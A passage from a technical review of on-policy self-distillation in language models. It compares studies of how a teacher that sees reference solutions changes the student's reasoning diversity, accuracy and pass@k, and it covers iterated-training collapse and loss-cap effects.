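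### What the controls rule out

The most obvious possible cause is that the training text was cut short. Answers averaged about 19,000 tokens before training, so the teacher scored only the opening of a typical answer, and the student might have lost the ability to write the rest. Kaur and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B with the same cut-off but a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, which was given the solution in one run and not in the other.

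| Teacher of Qwen3-1.7B | Solution in the teacher's prompt | Accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 37.2% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 39.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.0% | 68.9% |
| Copy of the student | Yes | 30.8% | 61.1% |

The larger teacher without the solution produces a small gain, and its interval just includes zero. But giving the same teacher the solution makes a difference of 4.2 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 6.5. Short training text cannot explain that difference, since both runs used it. Qiu and Agarwal also lengthened the training text in one run, and accuracy still ended below where it started.

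The table has no row for a teacher that is a copy of the student without the solution, because that teacher would make the same predictions as the student at the start, and the student would learn nothing. The experiment with the larger teacher is therefore the closest available test of the solution's effect, but it was run on one small model.

Another control varied the kind of text the teacher scores. When Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 problems with thinking on, its score fell from 59.1% to 53.2%. When they trained it with thinking off, it scored 59.0%. They tested it with thinking on in both cases. The damage thus seems to occur only when the teacher scores long deliberation.

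One reason may be that the solution changes the teacher's predictions more on thinking text than on non-thinking text. Qiu and Agarwal scored fixed answers using a thinking teacher with and without the solution. Adding the solution increased the teacher's divergence from the student by 0.069 per token on Qwen3-4B's thinking text and by only 0.035 on its non-thinking text. The ratio was also close to two for the other model sizes. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise shows a non-thinking answer by Qwen3-8B on which adding the solution barely changes the teacher's probabilities.

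### The answer alone against the full solution

Kaur and colleagues also varied how much information the teacher received. Some teachers received a complete worked solution and others only the final answer, such as $3\sqrt3/2$. Averaged over the five models, students of the full-solution teachers lost more accuracy than students of the answer-only teachers when they could write long answers. The full-solution students' answers also shrank to about 0.8 times their original length.

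This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a model keeps deliberating unless its prompt contains reasoning it can follow from beginning to end. But a worked solution differs from a bare answer in style as well as in information. The solution is polished and direct, and the prompt presents it as an example response, so the teacher may favor direct writing partly because it is imitating the example's style.

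In another run on Qwen3-8B, the teacher saw only the problem and an instruction to solve it concisely. The student's answers became shorter, though less so than with full solutions. When long answers were allowed, the student was less accurate than both the original model and the answer-only student. This suggests that pressure to write directly can lower accuracy even when the teacher sees no solution, so the larger losses from full solutions may come from the brevity they encourage as well as the information they contain.

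### Thinking and instruction-tuned models

An instruction-tuned model answers without a separate reasoning stage, so it should have fewer branching points to lose. Kaur and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained the models on 15,000 puzzles, then tested them on new puzzles and on the three competitions.

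They conclude that self-distillation helps instruction-tuned models more reliably, but this experiment supports it only weakly. In the main text, Qwen3-4B-Instruct improves from 52.7% to 55.9% on average, and OLMo-7B-Instruct from 47.4% to 49.4%. The appendix gives higher starting scores on the puzzles, which reduces both gains to 0.6 points, with intervals that include zero. On the appendix figures, the thinking version of OLMo gained the most, at 1.6 points, and is the only one of the four models whose interval is entirely above zero. The thinking version of Qwen lost 1.1 points, with an interval that also includes zero.

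The contrast is clearer in a second experiment, a reproduction of the training method SD-Zero. SD-Zero first trains a model to revise its own answers, then distils the revising model back into the one that writes the first answer. On the three competitions, self-distillation alone raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 44.0% to 48.0% but lowered the thinking model Qwen3-4B from 61.1% to 56.0%. After revision training, self-distillation raised the instruction-tuned model by another 2.6 points and lowered the thinking model by 3.3. The paper gives no intervals for these figures, but the difference between the two models is large and appears in both comparisons.

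### What the solution does at branching points

To measure branching, Kaur and colleagues had each model write one answer to each of sixty problems. They then computed the teacher's next-token probabilities for these same answers with and without privileged information. With this information, the median share of branching points in a thinking model fell from about 8.3% to 3.5% of tokens, and the share of locked positions rose. In an instruction-tuned model, the share of branching points barely changed.

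A teacher that knows where a solution is going should be more certain, so a fall in the rate of branching points is expected. The size of the fall is less certain, because memory limits forced the researchers to stop at 1,536 tokens when the teacher saw a full solution, compared with 3,072 otherwise. If branching is rarer early in an answer, part of the fall comes from the shorter text. The rates also describe the teacher's predictions, which the student is trained to imitate, so they don't measure what the student has learned.

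The training signal on words that begin a self-correction also changed sign when the teacher had answer information. Kaur and colleagues compared two Qwen3-8B teachers, one with this information in its prompt and one without, on the same text by the student, Qwen3-1.7B. The teacher without the information gave these words a higher probability than the student did, and the teacher with it gave them a lower one. This happened even in a correct answer, where the log ratio of the informed teacher's probability to the student's was −1.64 for "Maybe" and −12.70 for "but". The second figure means that the teacher's probability for "but" was over 300,000 times lower than the student's.

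Any teacher tends to give negative credit to words that the student samples. A change of sign between two teachers on the same words is therefore better evidence that the extra information is responsible. But the examples are a few short passages chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often the sign changes.

A teacher without the solution can even encourage more reconsideration than a student needs. In *Muted Distillation* (2026), a study of models that do multi-turn tasks, the teacher continued a student's unfinished thoughts. As the teacher read more of a thought before continuing it, the total thought grew longer, and the probability the teacher assigned to words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually" roughly doubled.

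The trained students' own writing shows a more modest change. After training with the unprivileged larger teacher, Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 3.79 times per 1,000 tokens, almost the same as before training (3.85). With the solution in the teacher's prompt, the figure fell to 2.54. But in the main experiment with five models, Kaur and colleagues found much smaller reductions relative to length:

| Markers per 1,000 tokens | Before | After |
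|---|---|---|
| Verification ("check", "verify") | 1.63 | 1.35 |
| Backtracking ("wait", "actually", "wrong") | 6.45 | 6.29 |
| Hedging ("maybe", "seems") | 3.79 | 3.62 |

Each answer contained about 19% fewer backtracking markers but was also about 21% shorter, so the models backtracked less mainly because they wrote less. Checking was the only behavior that became clearly less frequent relative to length.

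### Short budgets, long budgets and repeated attempts

The loss of accuracy depends on how long the model may write. The self-distilled models did as well as the originals or better with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but with 32,000 or more they did no better and usually did worse. A tight limit favors brief answers, as in the mathematics runs of Kim and colleagues, while a generous one gives the original model room to finish and to abandon a failed approach.

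An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a model's first approach works on half of all problems. On the others, it notices the failure and tries something else with probability $r$, and the new approach works half of the time. Its accuracy is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times r \times 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.25\,r.$$

If training lowers $r$ from 0.8 to 0.4, accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. But if the limit allows only one approach, $r$ has no effect, and the model that writes more briefly may be more accurate because it finishes more often.

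The same example explains why short reasoning does not harm the teacher's performance. Kaur and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen3 models on the competitions with the solutions in their prompts. The models' answers were much shorter, yet their pass@k stayed high and often rose. A model given the solution can start on a working approach every time, so it never needs to switch. The student learns to write as briefly as the teacher but still has to guess which approach will work.

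Pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in sixteen attempts, can hide most of the loss. On the half of problems where the first approach fails, the example model succeeds with probability 0.4 per attempt before training and 0.2 after. After training, it still solves 97% of those problems within sixteen attempts, so pass@16 over all problems falls by less than two points, while average accuracy falls by ten. Pass@16 would fall sharply only if the model almost stopped switching approaches.

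The measured results look similar. Pass@16 fell in all five models, but by only one to four problems out of ninety. Nine of the eleven problems lost across the models were from HMMT 2025, the hardest of the three competitions, as we would expect if switching matters most on hard problems. This is only weak evidence because so few problems were lost.

In the comparison of the two larger teachers, letting the teacher see the solution had no detectable effect on the student's pass@16. One student solved 62 of the ninety problems and the other 61, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about which student solved 62. The student whose teacher saw the solution also gave more distinct answers per problem, 6.68 against 5.98. It had become less accurate while its answers became more varied, the opposite of what Nicolicioiu and colleagues found on science questions. The experiments on thinking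 models are therefore good evidence that the model becomes less reliable, but weak evidence that it loses the ability to reach particular answers.

### Whether lost branching causes the lost accuracy

Kaur and colleagues present the loss of branching as a plausible explanation but say they have not established a cause. A direct test would exclude the student's branching points from the teacher's training signal and check whether accuracy recovers. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this test with Qwen3-1.7B. They ranked the tokens of each answer by the student's entropy and removed some of them from the loss. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025 and the frequency of the ten uncertainty markers from Kim and colleagues.

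| Tokens used in training | Markers per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10.3 | 38.1% |
| All | 7.9 | 33.9% |
| All but the 20% with the highest entropy | 9.8 | 31.4% |
| Only the half with the lowest entropy | 10.7 | 33.9% |
| Only the half with the highest entropy | 7.6 | 31.9% |

The loss of markers clearly comes from the high-entropy positions. Protecting those positions brought back the markers but not the accuracy. Peng and colleagues say this is because the protected student also missed the teacher's useful corrections. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a student that received no corrections would have stayed at 38.1%. Training on the low-entropy half must also have done harm, perhaps by teaching the student to skip steps. The test has only thirty questions, so the differences between the trained models may be noise, but all of them finished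 well below the starting score.

Kaur and colleagues ran a related check with the larger teacher that did not see the solution. Training Qwen3-1.7B on the uncertainty markers alone, about 1% of the text, gave 38.5% accuracy. Training on an equally small random selection of tokens gave 38.6%, and training on all tokens gave 39.2%. They suggest that the random selection included important choices at ordinary words. The scores are too close to show that the markers matter more than other tokens.

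Closing a branching point would also be harmless if the teacher closed the branches that lead to wrong answers. Qiu and Agarwal tested this at about 150 points per model, each shortly before the student made a mistake. At each point, the student wrote four continuations of 128 tokens. The researchers picked one by the student's own probabilities and one by how much more likely it was under the teacher, which had the solution, than under the student. They then measured how often each pick led to a correct answer. For Qwen3-1.7B, the teacher's pick did so 5.7 percentage points more often. For the 4B and 8B models, the differences were +0.7 and −1.2 percentage points, both within the uncertainty. In these larger models, having the solution did not measurably help the teacher choose between branches, although averaging over 128 tokens could hide a preference confined to a single decisive token.

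## What repeated rounds and a moving teacher add

Kaur and colleagues found lower accuracy after a single training run with a frozen teacher. In many other methods, the teacher changes as the student trains, or the trained student becomes the teacher for another round. These loops can reduce diversity even when the teacher has no privileged information, so measuring the effect of that information requires knowing how much diversity the loop loses without it.

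### Diversity lost by chance

Suppose a model solves a problem by route A with probability 0.75 and by route B with probability 0.25. In each round it writes $N$ answers, and a new model learns to reproduce exactly the proportions among them. Let diversity be the probability that two answers from the same model follow different routes:

$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

It starts at 0.375. Two answers from the new model trace back to the same training answer with probability $1/N$, in which case they agree. Otherwise they trace back to two independent answers from the old model, which differ with probability $D_t$. Therefore

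$$\mathbb{E}[D_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) D_t.$$

With $N = 8$, ten rounds reduce the expected diversity from 0.375 to about 0.099.

This loop has no bias toward route A, whose average share stays at 75%. In a quarter of runs, route B eventually takes over completely. In the demonstration feedback loop, by contrast, the common route gains share on average. An experiment could separate the two effects by following many questions and counting how often the initially rarer route ends up dominant.

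Real training loses much less diversity to chance, because each update moves the model only slightly and the random errors in successive updates largely cancel. If a round moves the model a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards the sampled proportions, the factor becomes $1 - \varepsilon^2/N$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $N = 8$, diversity takes about 55,000 rounds to halve, compared with about five when each model fits its sample exactly.

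In self-distillation, random sampling of the student's text does not by itself change the model. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) points out that the loss is zero when the teacher has the same weights, prompt and settings as the student. Chance affects training through the demonstrations. If route B has a probability of 0.2 per rollout, a group of eight rollouts contains no route-B answer 17% of the time, and no teacher is given that route in that step. Small updates average out much of this noise, so chance alone is unlikely to explain narrowing within a few hundred steps.

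### Sampling from beliefs or picking the best one

Cognitive scientists studied similar loops as a model of how languages change. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed a chain of learners, each of whom learns a language from what the previous one said. The learners all start with the same prior beliefs about which languages are likely, and each updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule before adopting a language.

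If learners draw a language at random from their updated beliefs, the chain converges to the prior. In the long run, each language appears with its prior probability, regardless of what the first speaker used. If learners always adopt the most probable language, the chain can exaggerate the prior.

Suppose two languages have prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and each learner hears one word, which fits the speaker's language with probability 0.55 and otherwise fits the other. A learner who always picks the more probable language will pick the first even after hearing a word that fits the second, because $0.6 \times 0.45 = 0.27$ is greater than $0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.22$. A chain of such learners never uses the second language again, while a chain of learners who sample a language according to its posterior probability uses it 40% of the time.

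The resampling calculation corresponds to a learner that has no prior preference among proportions and adopts the most probable one, which is exactly the proportion in the data. If each learner instead drew a proportion from its updated beliefs, expected diversity would settle at one third rather than fall to zero, but the proportions would eventually stop reflecting that route A was originally more common.

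Training a language model on text is closer to picking the best hypothesis than to sampling one, with the initial weights acting roughly as the prior. The sampling temperature also matters, because sampling whole answers at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. At $T = 0.8$, a three-to-one ratio between two routes becomes 3.9 to one after one round and about 29 to one after five. This sharpening cannot explain the losses that Kim and colleagues found in mathematics, because they sampled their training rollouts at a temperature of 1.

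### Repeated regression on a model's own predictions

A loop can also lose detail without any sampling. In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) studied a regression problem in which a model fits noisy labels and then repeatedly fits its own predictions. Each round of training selects the function with the smallest regularisation penalty, for example the smoothest one, among those whose mean squared error is at most $\epsilon$.

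The solution is a weighted sum of basis functions. Let $z_{k,t}$ be the component of the labels along the $k$-th of them in round $t$, and let $d_k$ be larger for basis functions that the penalty disfavors less. One round of fitting gives

$$z_{k,t+1} = \frac{d_k}{d_k + c_t}\, z_{k,t},$$

where $c_t > 0$ is the regularisation strength that brings the error exactly to $\epsilon$. After several rounds, the original component has shrunk by the product of these factors. With $c = 0.1$ throughout, a component with $d = 1$ keeps 91% of its size per round and one with $d = 0.1$ keeps 50%. After five rounds they keep 62% and 3%, so the function consists almost entirely of the first.

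In the actual procedure, $c_t$ tends to rise, because the predictions shrink while the permitted error stays the same. Eventually the zero function is within the permitted error of the labels, and the solution collapses to zero. For $K$ training points with original label vector $y_0$, Mobahi and colleagues prove that this cannot happen for at least

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\|y_0\|}{\sqrt{K\epsilon}} - 1\right)$$

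rounds, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest $d_k$ to the smallest.

The early rounds can help because the components that shrink fastest often contain noise. On eleven noisy points from a sine curve, self-distillation first improved the fit and then made it too smooth, and the solution collapsed after the fourth fit. Over more than ten rounds, image classifiers' accuracy on test images also rose and then fell, while their accuracy on the original training labels declined. Earlier studies stopped after one or two rounds, which was too early to show the later fall in test accuracy.

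This result is only loosely related to a loss of alternative answers. The basis functions describe how predictions vary from one input to another, so losing them makes the model's predictions for different questions more similar. It does not necessarily make the model more certain of one answer to each question. The result also depends on the permitted error $\epsilon$, because if $\epsilon$ is zero, every round reproduces the same predictions.

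### Model collapse and fresh data

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues studied what happens when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. As Robert and Qader describe it, rare but valid outputs disappear first, and then the model converges to a narrow range around a single mode. Rare outputs go first because each generation trains on a finite sample. An answer with probability 0.01 is missing from a sample of 100 about 37% of the time, and if the next model gives it zero probability, it cannot return.

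Gerstgrasser and colleagues then showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this outcome depends on synthetic data replacing the real data. If both accumulate, the error stays bounded. In the resampling example, suppose the pool starts with eight real answers, six by route A and two by route B, and each round adds eight answers drawn from the current pool. The round that brings the pool to $n$ batches of eight multiplies expected diversity by $1 - 1/(8n^2)$, so the losses shrink each round. Expected diversity never falls below about 0.346, whereas with replacement it falls toward zero.

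Neither result transfers directly to self-distillation with reference solutions. Robert and Qader note that this method reintroduces real data at every step, but in the teacher's prompt rather than the student's training text. They conclude that model collapse describes the pattern of narrowing but not its cause.

This difference affects how much fresh data helps. In the accumulation result, the model learns directly from the real answers, whereas in self-distillation a real solution affects only how the teacher scores the student's text. It therefore cannot teach the later steps of a route that the student never starts. A dataset with one solution per question also contains no variety for that question, however often the solution is reused. SDPO can also run without any outside solutions.

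The mechanism behind model collapse doesn't directly apply here either, because the teacher's scores can raise a token's probability even if the student didn't sample it. An alternative can still disappear, but it takes more than one unlucky sample to remove it.

### Self-distillation without privileged information

The code-generation method of Zhang and colleagues provides a useful contrast because it uses no privileged information. They trained six models on their own unchecked programs, one for each of about 10,000 problems. Besides the large gains for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they report results for five other models on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark:

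| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 76.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 24.0% |

Pass@5 rose in every model, and in all the Qwen models it rose more than pass@1. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method preserves diversity, but the evidence is weaker outside the Qwen family, where extra attempts added less after training than before. On an older version of the benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B's pass@1 rose from 67.6% to 70.7% while its pass@5 fell from 83.4% to 82.1%. The drop is about five problems out of 374, so it may be noise, but it is consistent with a loss of diversity even though the method uses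 no privileged information.

The sampling settings help explain the good results. A model that trains on text sampled at a high temperature learns a flatter distribution, so at $T = 2$ a three-to-one ratio between two tokens becomes about 1.7 to one. Cutting off unlikely tokens during sampling keeps the flattening from also making mistakes more likely. In a search over settings for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the best run sampled at a temperature of 2 from only the ten most likely tokens at each step. Changing the original model's temperature achieved far less, since its pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% at every temperature tested.

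Self-training can therefore widen a model's distribution as well as narrow it, depending on how the model generates its training text. However, Zhang and colleagues trained for only one round, so their results do not show what happens when the trained model generates the next dataset. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that training on a model's own unfiltered outputs can lower performance, while training on outputs that pass the model's strict checks improves it in several domains.

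### Frozen, averaged and fully updated teachers

In self-distillation with privileged information, the teacher can keep the initial weights, copy the student's weights after every update, or follow them slowly through a running average:

$$\theta_T \leftarrow \rho\,\theta_T + (1-\rho)\,\theta_S.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, the initial weights make up half of the average after about 14 updates and 0.6% after 100. The teacher changes smoothly, but by the end of a typical run the original model's weights contribute almost nothing to it directly.

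Freezing the teacher does not prevent the student from becoming more certain. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics runs, self-distillation with a frozen teacher lowered the token entropy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 0.378 to 0.248, while GRPO raised it to 0.401. The untrained model's entropy was 0.218 when it wrote with a solution in its prompt, so the student moved much of the way towards its teacher's level. This comparison is approximate because the texts may come from different problems. In Qwen3-8B with thinking off, self-distillation left entropy almost unchanged at 0.10, while GRPO raised it to 0.29.

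A frozen teacher limits how far this can go, because the way it responds to a solution doesn't change. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with thinking on, its answers first became much shorter and then somewhat longer again. They suggest that the shorter answers were less informative demonstrations, so the frozen teacher expressed more uncertainty when given them. If so, the loop partly corrected itself, but they did not test this explanation separately.

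Kim and colleagues compared a frozen teacher with a running average at $\rho = 0.95$, using the DeepSeek model. With the moving teacher, answers shortened more sharply and accuracy fell further. They attribute this to a loop in which a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher, which makes the student more confident still. This loop doesn't require the demonstrations to favor one route, since a teacher can become more confident about every solution it sees. It adds to the growing preference for common answers derived earlier for a teacher that follows the student without a penalty.

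A frozen teacher cannot use anything the student learns, which Robert and Qader argue limits later improvement. They also argue that copying the student into the teacher at every step removes any independent reference. This trade-off may be why the best choice differs between tasks. Hübotter and colleagues found a running-average teacher slightly better than a frozen one on programming problems, where the student was improving. Kim and colleagues found it worse in mathematics, where the student was losing accuracy.

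An intermediate choice is to replace the teacher only after the student's reward has increased. Robert and Qader describe one such method, CGTR. In tests without privileged information, its developers found that replacing the teacher at fixed intervals can commit the loop to learning from a student that is already getting worse. Robert and Qader also warn that such collapses have appeared only after several hundred steps, so a short comparison can make a moving teacher look safer than it is.

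### When the student becomes the next teacher

In *ReSAIL*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a frozen teacher to train a student, then made that student the teacher for the next round. Their models acted as agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The teacher saw a short summary of a whole attempt, including the outcome, while the student saw only the events so far. Each of the three rounds used newly collected attempts and thirty updates.

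The table shows how often Qwen3-8B completed tasks outside the training distribution. The original model succeeded 57.0% of the time. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on its own successful attempts. EPD trains the student on text the teacher wrote while it could see the summary. OEL and this version of SDPO have the teacher score text the student wrote.

| Method | Summary for the teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
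|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection fine-tuning | No | 60.4% | 61.2% | 63.8% |
| GRPO | No | 62.8% | 65.4% | 62.2% |
| EPD | Yes | 62.0% | 56.0% | 46.6% |
| SDPO | Yes | 66.1% | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| OEL | Yes | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |

The methods with privileged information improved the model in the first round, but by the end of the third it was worse than the original. The methods without privileged information changed the model less and kept their gains. EPD declined even though its student learns from teacher-written text, so scoring the student's own text cannot be the only cause of the decline.

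However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the privileged information, because rejection fine-tuning and GRPO used only successful attempts, while the other methods also used failed ones. The decline also varied between settings. The smaller Qwen3-4B kept improving with SDPO on familiar household tasks, from 52.3% after the first round to 58.9% after the third.

Jin and colleagues then tested whether training the student also damages the next teacher. They gave successive versions of Qwen3-4B the same tasks, with and without the same summaries. These versions came from OEL with two changes: training used only the 5% of steps where the summary most affected the teacher's predictions, and it balanced the loss across attempts. In some runs they also added a retention penalty, which keeps the student's predictions close to the current teacher's when both see the summary:

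$$L_{\text{ret}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid h,c)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid h,c)\big).$$

In this expression $h$ is the history of the attempt and $c$ is the summary.

| Model | No retention, no summary | No retention, with summary | Retention, no summary | Retention, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.6% | 49.2% | 39.6% | 49.2% |
| After round 1 | 60.4% | 61.5% | 57.3% | 58.9% |
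| After round 2 | 58.9% | 52.6% | 63.5% | 69.8% |
| After round 3 | 45.6% | 44.8% | 67.2% | 70.3% |

The summary raised the original model's success by 9.6 points, but without retention it added only 1.1 points after the first round. Some of this drop is intended, since the student should learn what the summary used to supply. But by the third round, success with the summary had itself fallen from 61.5% to 44.8%, so the next student would have had a considerably worse teacher.

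This can happen because the teacher and student share weights. Training the student without the summary also changes how the model responds when the summary is present, and the ordinary loss doesn't constrain that response. Robert and Qader argue that privileged information automatically keeps the teacher different from the student, but Jin and colleagues' results suggest that this difference can shrink over repeated rounds.

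With the retention penalty, success rose in every round, both with and without the summary. But a similar penalty on predictions made without the summary worked almost as well for the final student, which succeeded 65.9% of the time, compared with 67.2% under the retention penalty. For the student's own performance, staying close to the model at the start of each round seems to matter more than preserving its use of the summary. The choice of penalty mattered more for success with the summary, which after the third round was 70.3% under the retention penalty and 62.2% under the other. The experiments measured success, not the number of different solutions, so they show the teacher deteriorating but do not establish that solutions became less diverse.

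*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) gives similar evidence from another kind of agent training. The researchers collected attempts that the model made with privileged information in its prompt, then trained the same model on them with that information either kept or removed. Keeping it could raise the model's success whether or not the model had the information when tested. Removing it could make success collapse in both cases, even with a correction for the change of prompt.

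Such agents can collapse without their outputs becoming less varied. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, ordinary self-distillation raised Qwen3-4B's token entropy from 0.009 to 1.27 within twelve steps, while its reward on training tasks fell to zero. According to the researchers, the student cannot reproduce the teacher's choices without the teacher's information, so it spreads its probability over many poor actions.

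## How much of the effect comes from the privileged information

Most of the explanations so far attribute the loss of diversity to the solution in the teacher's prompt, but several studies from the second half of 2026 question whether the solution's content matters. Adding a solution also adds a long piece of mathematical text with its own style. In many experiments, the teacher also has the advantage of a thinking mode, which is turned off for the student. Any of these differences could change the student.

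Studies try to separate the possible causes by giving the teacher the solution to a different problem, only the final answer, or no reference at all, and by switching its thinking mode on or off. Most measured only accuracy, so they test why self-distillation improves accuracy more directly than why it reduces diversity.

### Removing the solution

Adhinarta and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models using OPSD, with the student's thinking mode off. The teacher's prompt contained the problem's own solution, another problem's solution, or a blank where the solution would go. The table gives accuracy averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Thinking was also off during testing, and each condition had four training runs.

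| Model | Before training | Thinking teacher, own solution | Thinking teacher, another problem's solution | Thinking teacher, no solution | Non-thinking teacher, own solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.1% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.0% | 45.8% | 46.1% | 34.4% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.3% | 33.1% | 33.2% | 44.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.8% | 50.8% | 52.1% | 55.7% | 23.8% |

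Most of the gain comes from the teacher's thinking mode. With a non-thinking teacher, even the correct solution adds at most 2.3 points. Replacing the correct solution with one from another problem makes almost no difference, but having some solution in the prompt can matter a lot, helping the two smaller models and hurting the two larger ones. Leaving the solution's place empty is not entirely neutral, because the rest of the prompt still refers to a reference solution and encourages the teacher to explore and backtrack.

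The students of thinking teachers apparently learned to deliberate even with thinking mode off. Their answers became 2.7 to 5.8 times longer, and in some runs more than half of the answers contained a stray marker for the end of a thinking block. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct has no thinking switch, so the researchers compared two teachers for it. Using a copy of the student as the teacher raised accuracy by 3.6 points on average, while using a separate thinking model raised it by 13.8.

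Qiu and Agarwal found the same pattern on five competitions. After 100 updates, students whose thinking teacher did not see the solution scored higher than students whose teacher did, by 1.4 points for the 1.7B model, 15.2 for the 4B and 8.6 for the 8B, although the interval for the 1.7B model includes zero. After 20 updates, the students whose teacher saw the solution were slightly ahead, so the solution may help briefly.

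The teacher could use the solution to reach the right answer, but it usually missed errors in the student's work. On problems that a model had never solved in twelve attempts, it solved 41% to 64% with the solution and 0% to 3% without it. When asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, it recognised at most 25.5% of the attempts that contained an error.

*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* varies how much of the solution a thinking teacher sees, from the bare answer (13 tokens on average) to a complete reasoning trace (4,916). After 100 steps, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy had risen by 1.8 points with no reference, 1.7 with another problem's answer, 2.4 with the bare answer, 3.1 with a polished solution and 2.4 with the full trace. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no reference was no longer statistically significant after correction for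 the number of comparisons. Solution content does sometimes help, since the full trace improved SmolLM3-3B's accuracy by 2.0 points over no reference at step 50.

In the same study, accuracy fell below its starting level when the student wrote long thinking text during training. This happened whether the teacher was given the bare answer, the polished solution or the full trace, so the harm does not require a long solution. However, switching to thinking text also meant that the teacher scored a smaller share of each response.

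### Replacing it with another problem's solution

In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a worked example and told it that the example came from a different problem and was not a hint for the current one. Training still raised accuracy on all three competitions, usually by more than when the teacher was given the correct solution. For Qwen3-4B, repeating one algebra example throughout training was enough to raise accuracy, even when the example contained an error that changed its final answer.

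Other contexts lowered the same model's accuracy on AIME 2024, with thinking off for both teacher and student. Accuracy fell from 23.2% to 18.7% with either the correct answer alone or worked physics problems, and to 5.2% with the example "1+1". Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a substantial mathematical solution makes the teacher behave usefully, even if it solves a different problem.

Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, report an even larger effect. With a non-thinking teacher, Qwen3-8B's average on four mathematics tests rose from 35.6% to 59.5% with the correct solutions and to 67.6% with mismatched ones. They also split the difference between teacher and student into two parts:

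$$\log p_T - \log p_S = (\log p_T - \log p_N) + (\log p_N - \log p_S),$$

where $p_N$ is the teacher's prediction without the solution. The first part comes from the solution, and the second from any other difference between teacher and student, such as thinking mode. The students' predictions moved more in the direction of the model's thinking mode than in the direction of the first part. But contexts from other problems reproduced much of both alignments, so they are weak evidence about what the student learned. The main comparisons measure accuracy, not diversity.

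These large gains with non-thinking teachers are hard to reconcile with the table above, where the same kind of teacher barely helped Qwen3-8B. Qiu and Agarwal likewise found no lasting gains when teacher and student used the same thinking mode. One possible reason is the cap that OPSD puts on each vocabulary entry's contribution to the loss:

$$L = \sum_v \min\!\left(p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},\; \tau\right).$$

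Adhinarta and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.05 or 0.06, as did Qiu and Agarwal. Ichihara and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ for Qwen3-4B and $10^{-7}$ for Qwen3-8B. Shrestha and Tessier used $10^{-7}$ with non-thinking teachers.

Such a small cap can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Their contributions to the loss are −0.091 and 0.112. Without a cap, training moves the student back towards an even split. With a cap of $10^{-6}$, the second contribution is constant, so it has no gradient. The student can then lower the loss only by making the first token more likely, and the loss keeps falling as the second token's probability approaches zero. A cap of 0.05 lets small gaps close normally, but in this example it also stops the correction once the student gives the second token less than about 0.45.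 The cap could therefore narrow the student's predictions even without privileged information.

When Ichihara and colleagues gave the teacher of Qwen3-4B only the problem, with thinking off for both models, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 23.2% to 1.2%. If the prompts were identical, the student should have had nothing to learn. Under a tiny cap, however, rounding errors could grow into large changes, which could explain the drop. The gains with unrelated solutions might then come partly from the loss function rather than the teacher's behaviour.

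The studies differ in more than the cap. Shrestha and Tessier also trained for longer and on longer answers, and in testing they penalized repetition for the students of non-thinking teachers but not for the students of thinking teachers. Repeating the experiments with a cap of 0.05 would show how much the cap matters.

### SDPO on unseen problems

To test SDPO on programming problems not used in training, Adhinarta and colleagues split the original benchmark in half, trained on one half and tested on both. As in the original experiment, they hid some of each training problem's test cases. They ran SDPO and GRPO four times each, with 200 steps per run.

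| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, training problems with hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
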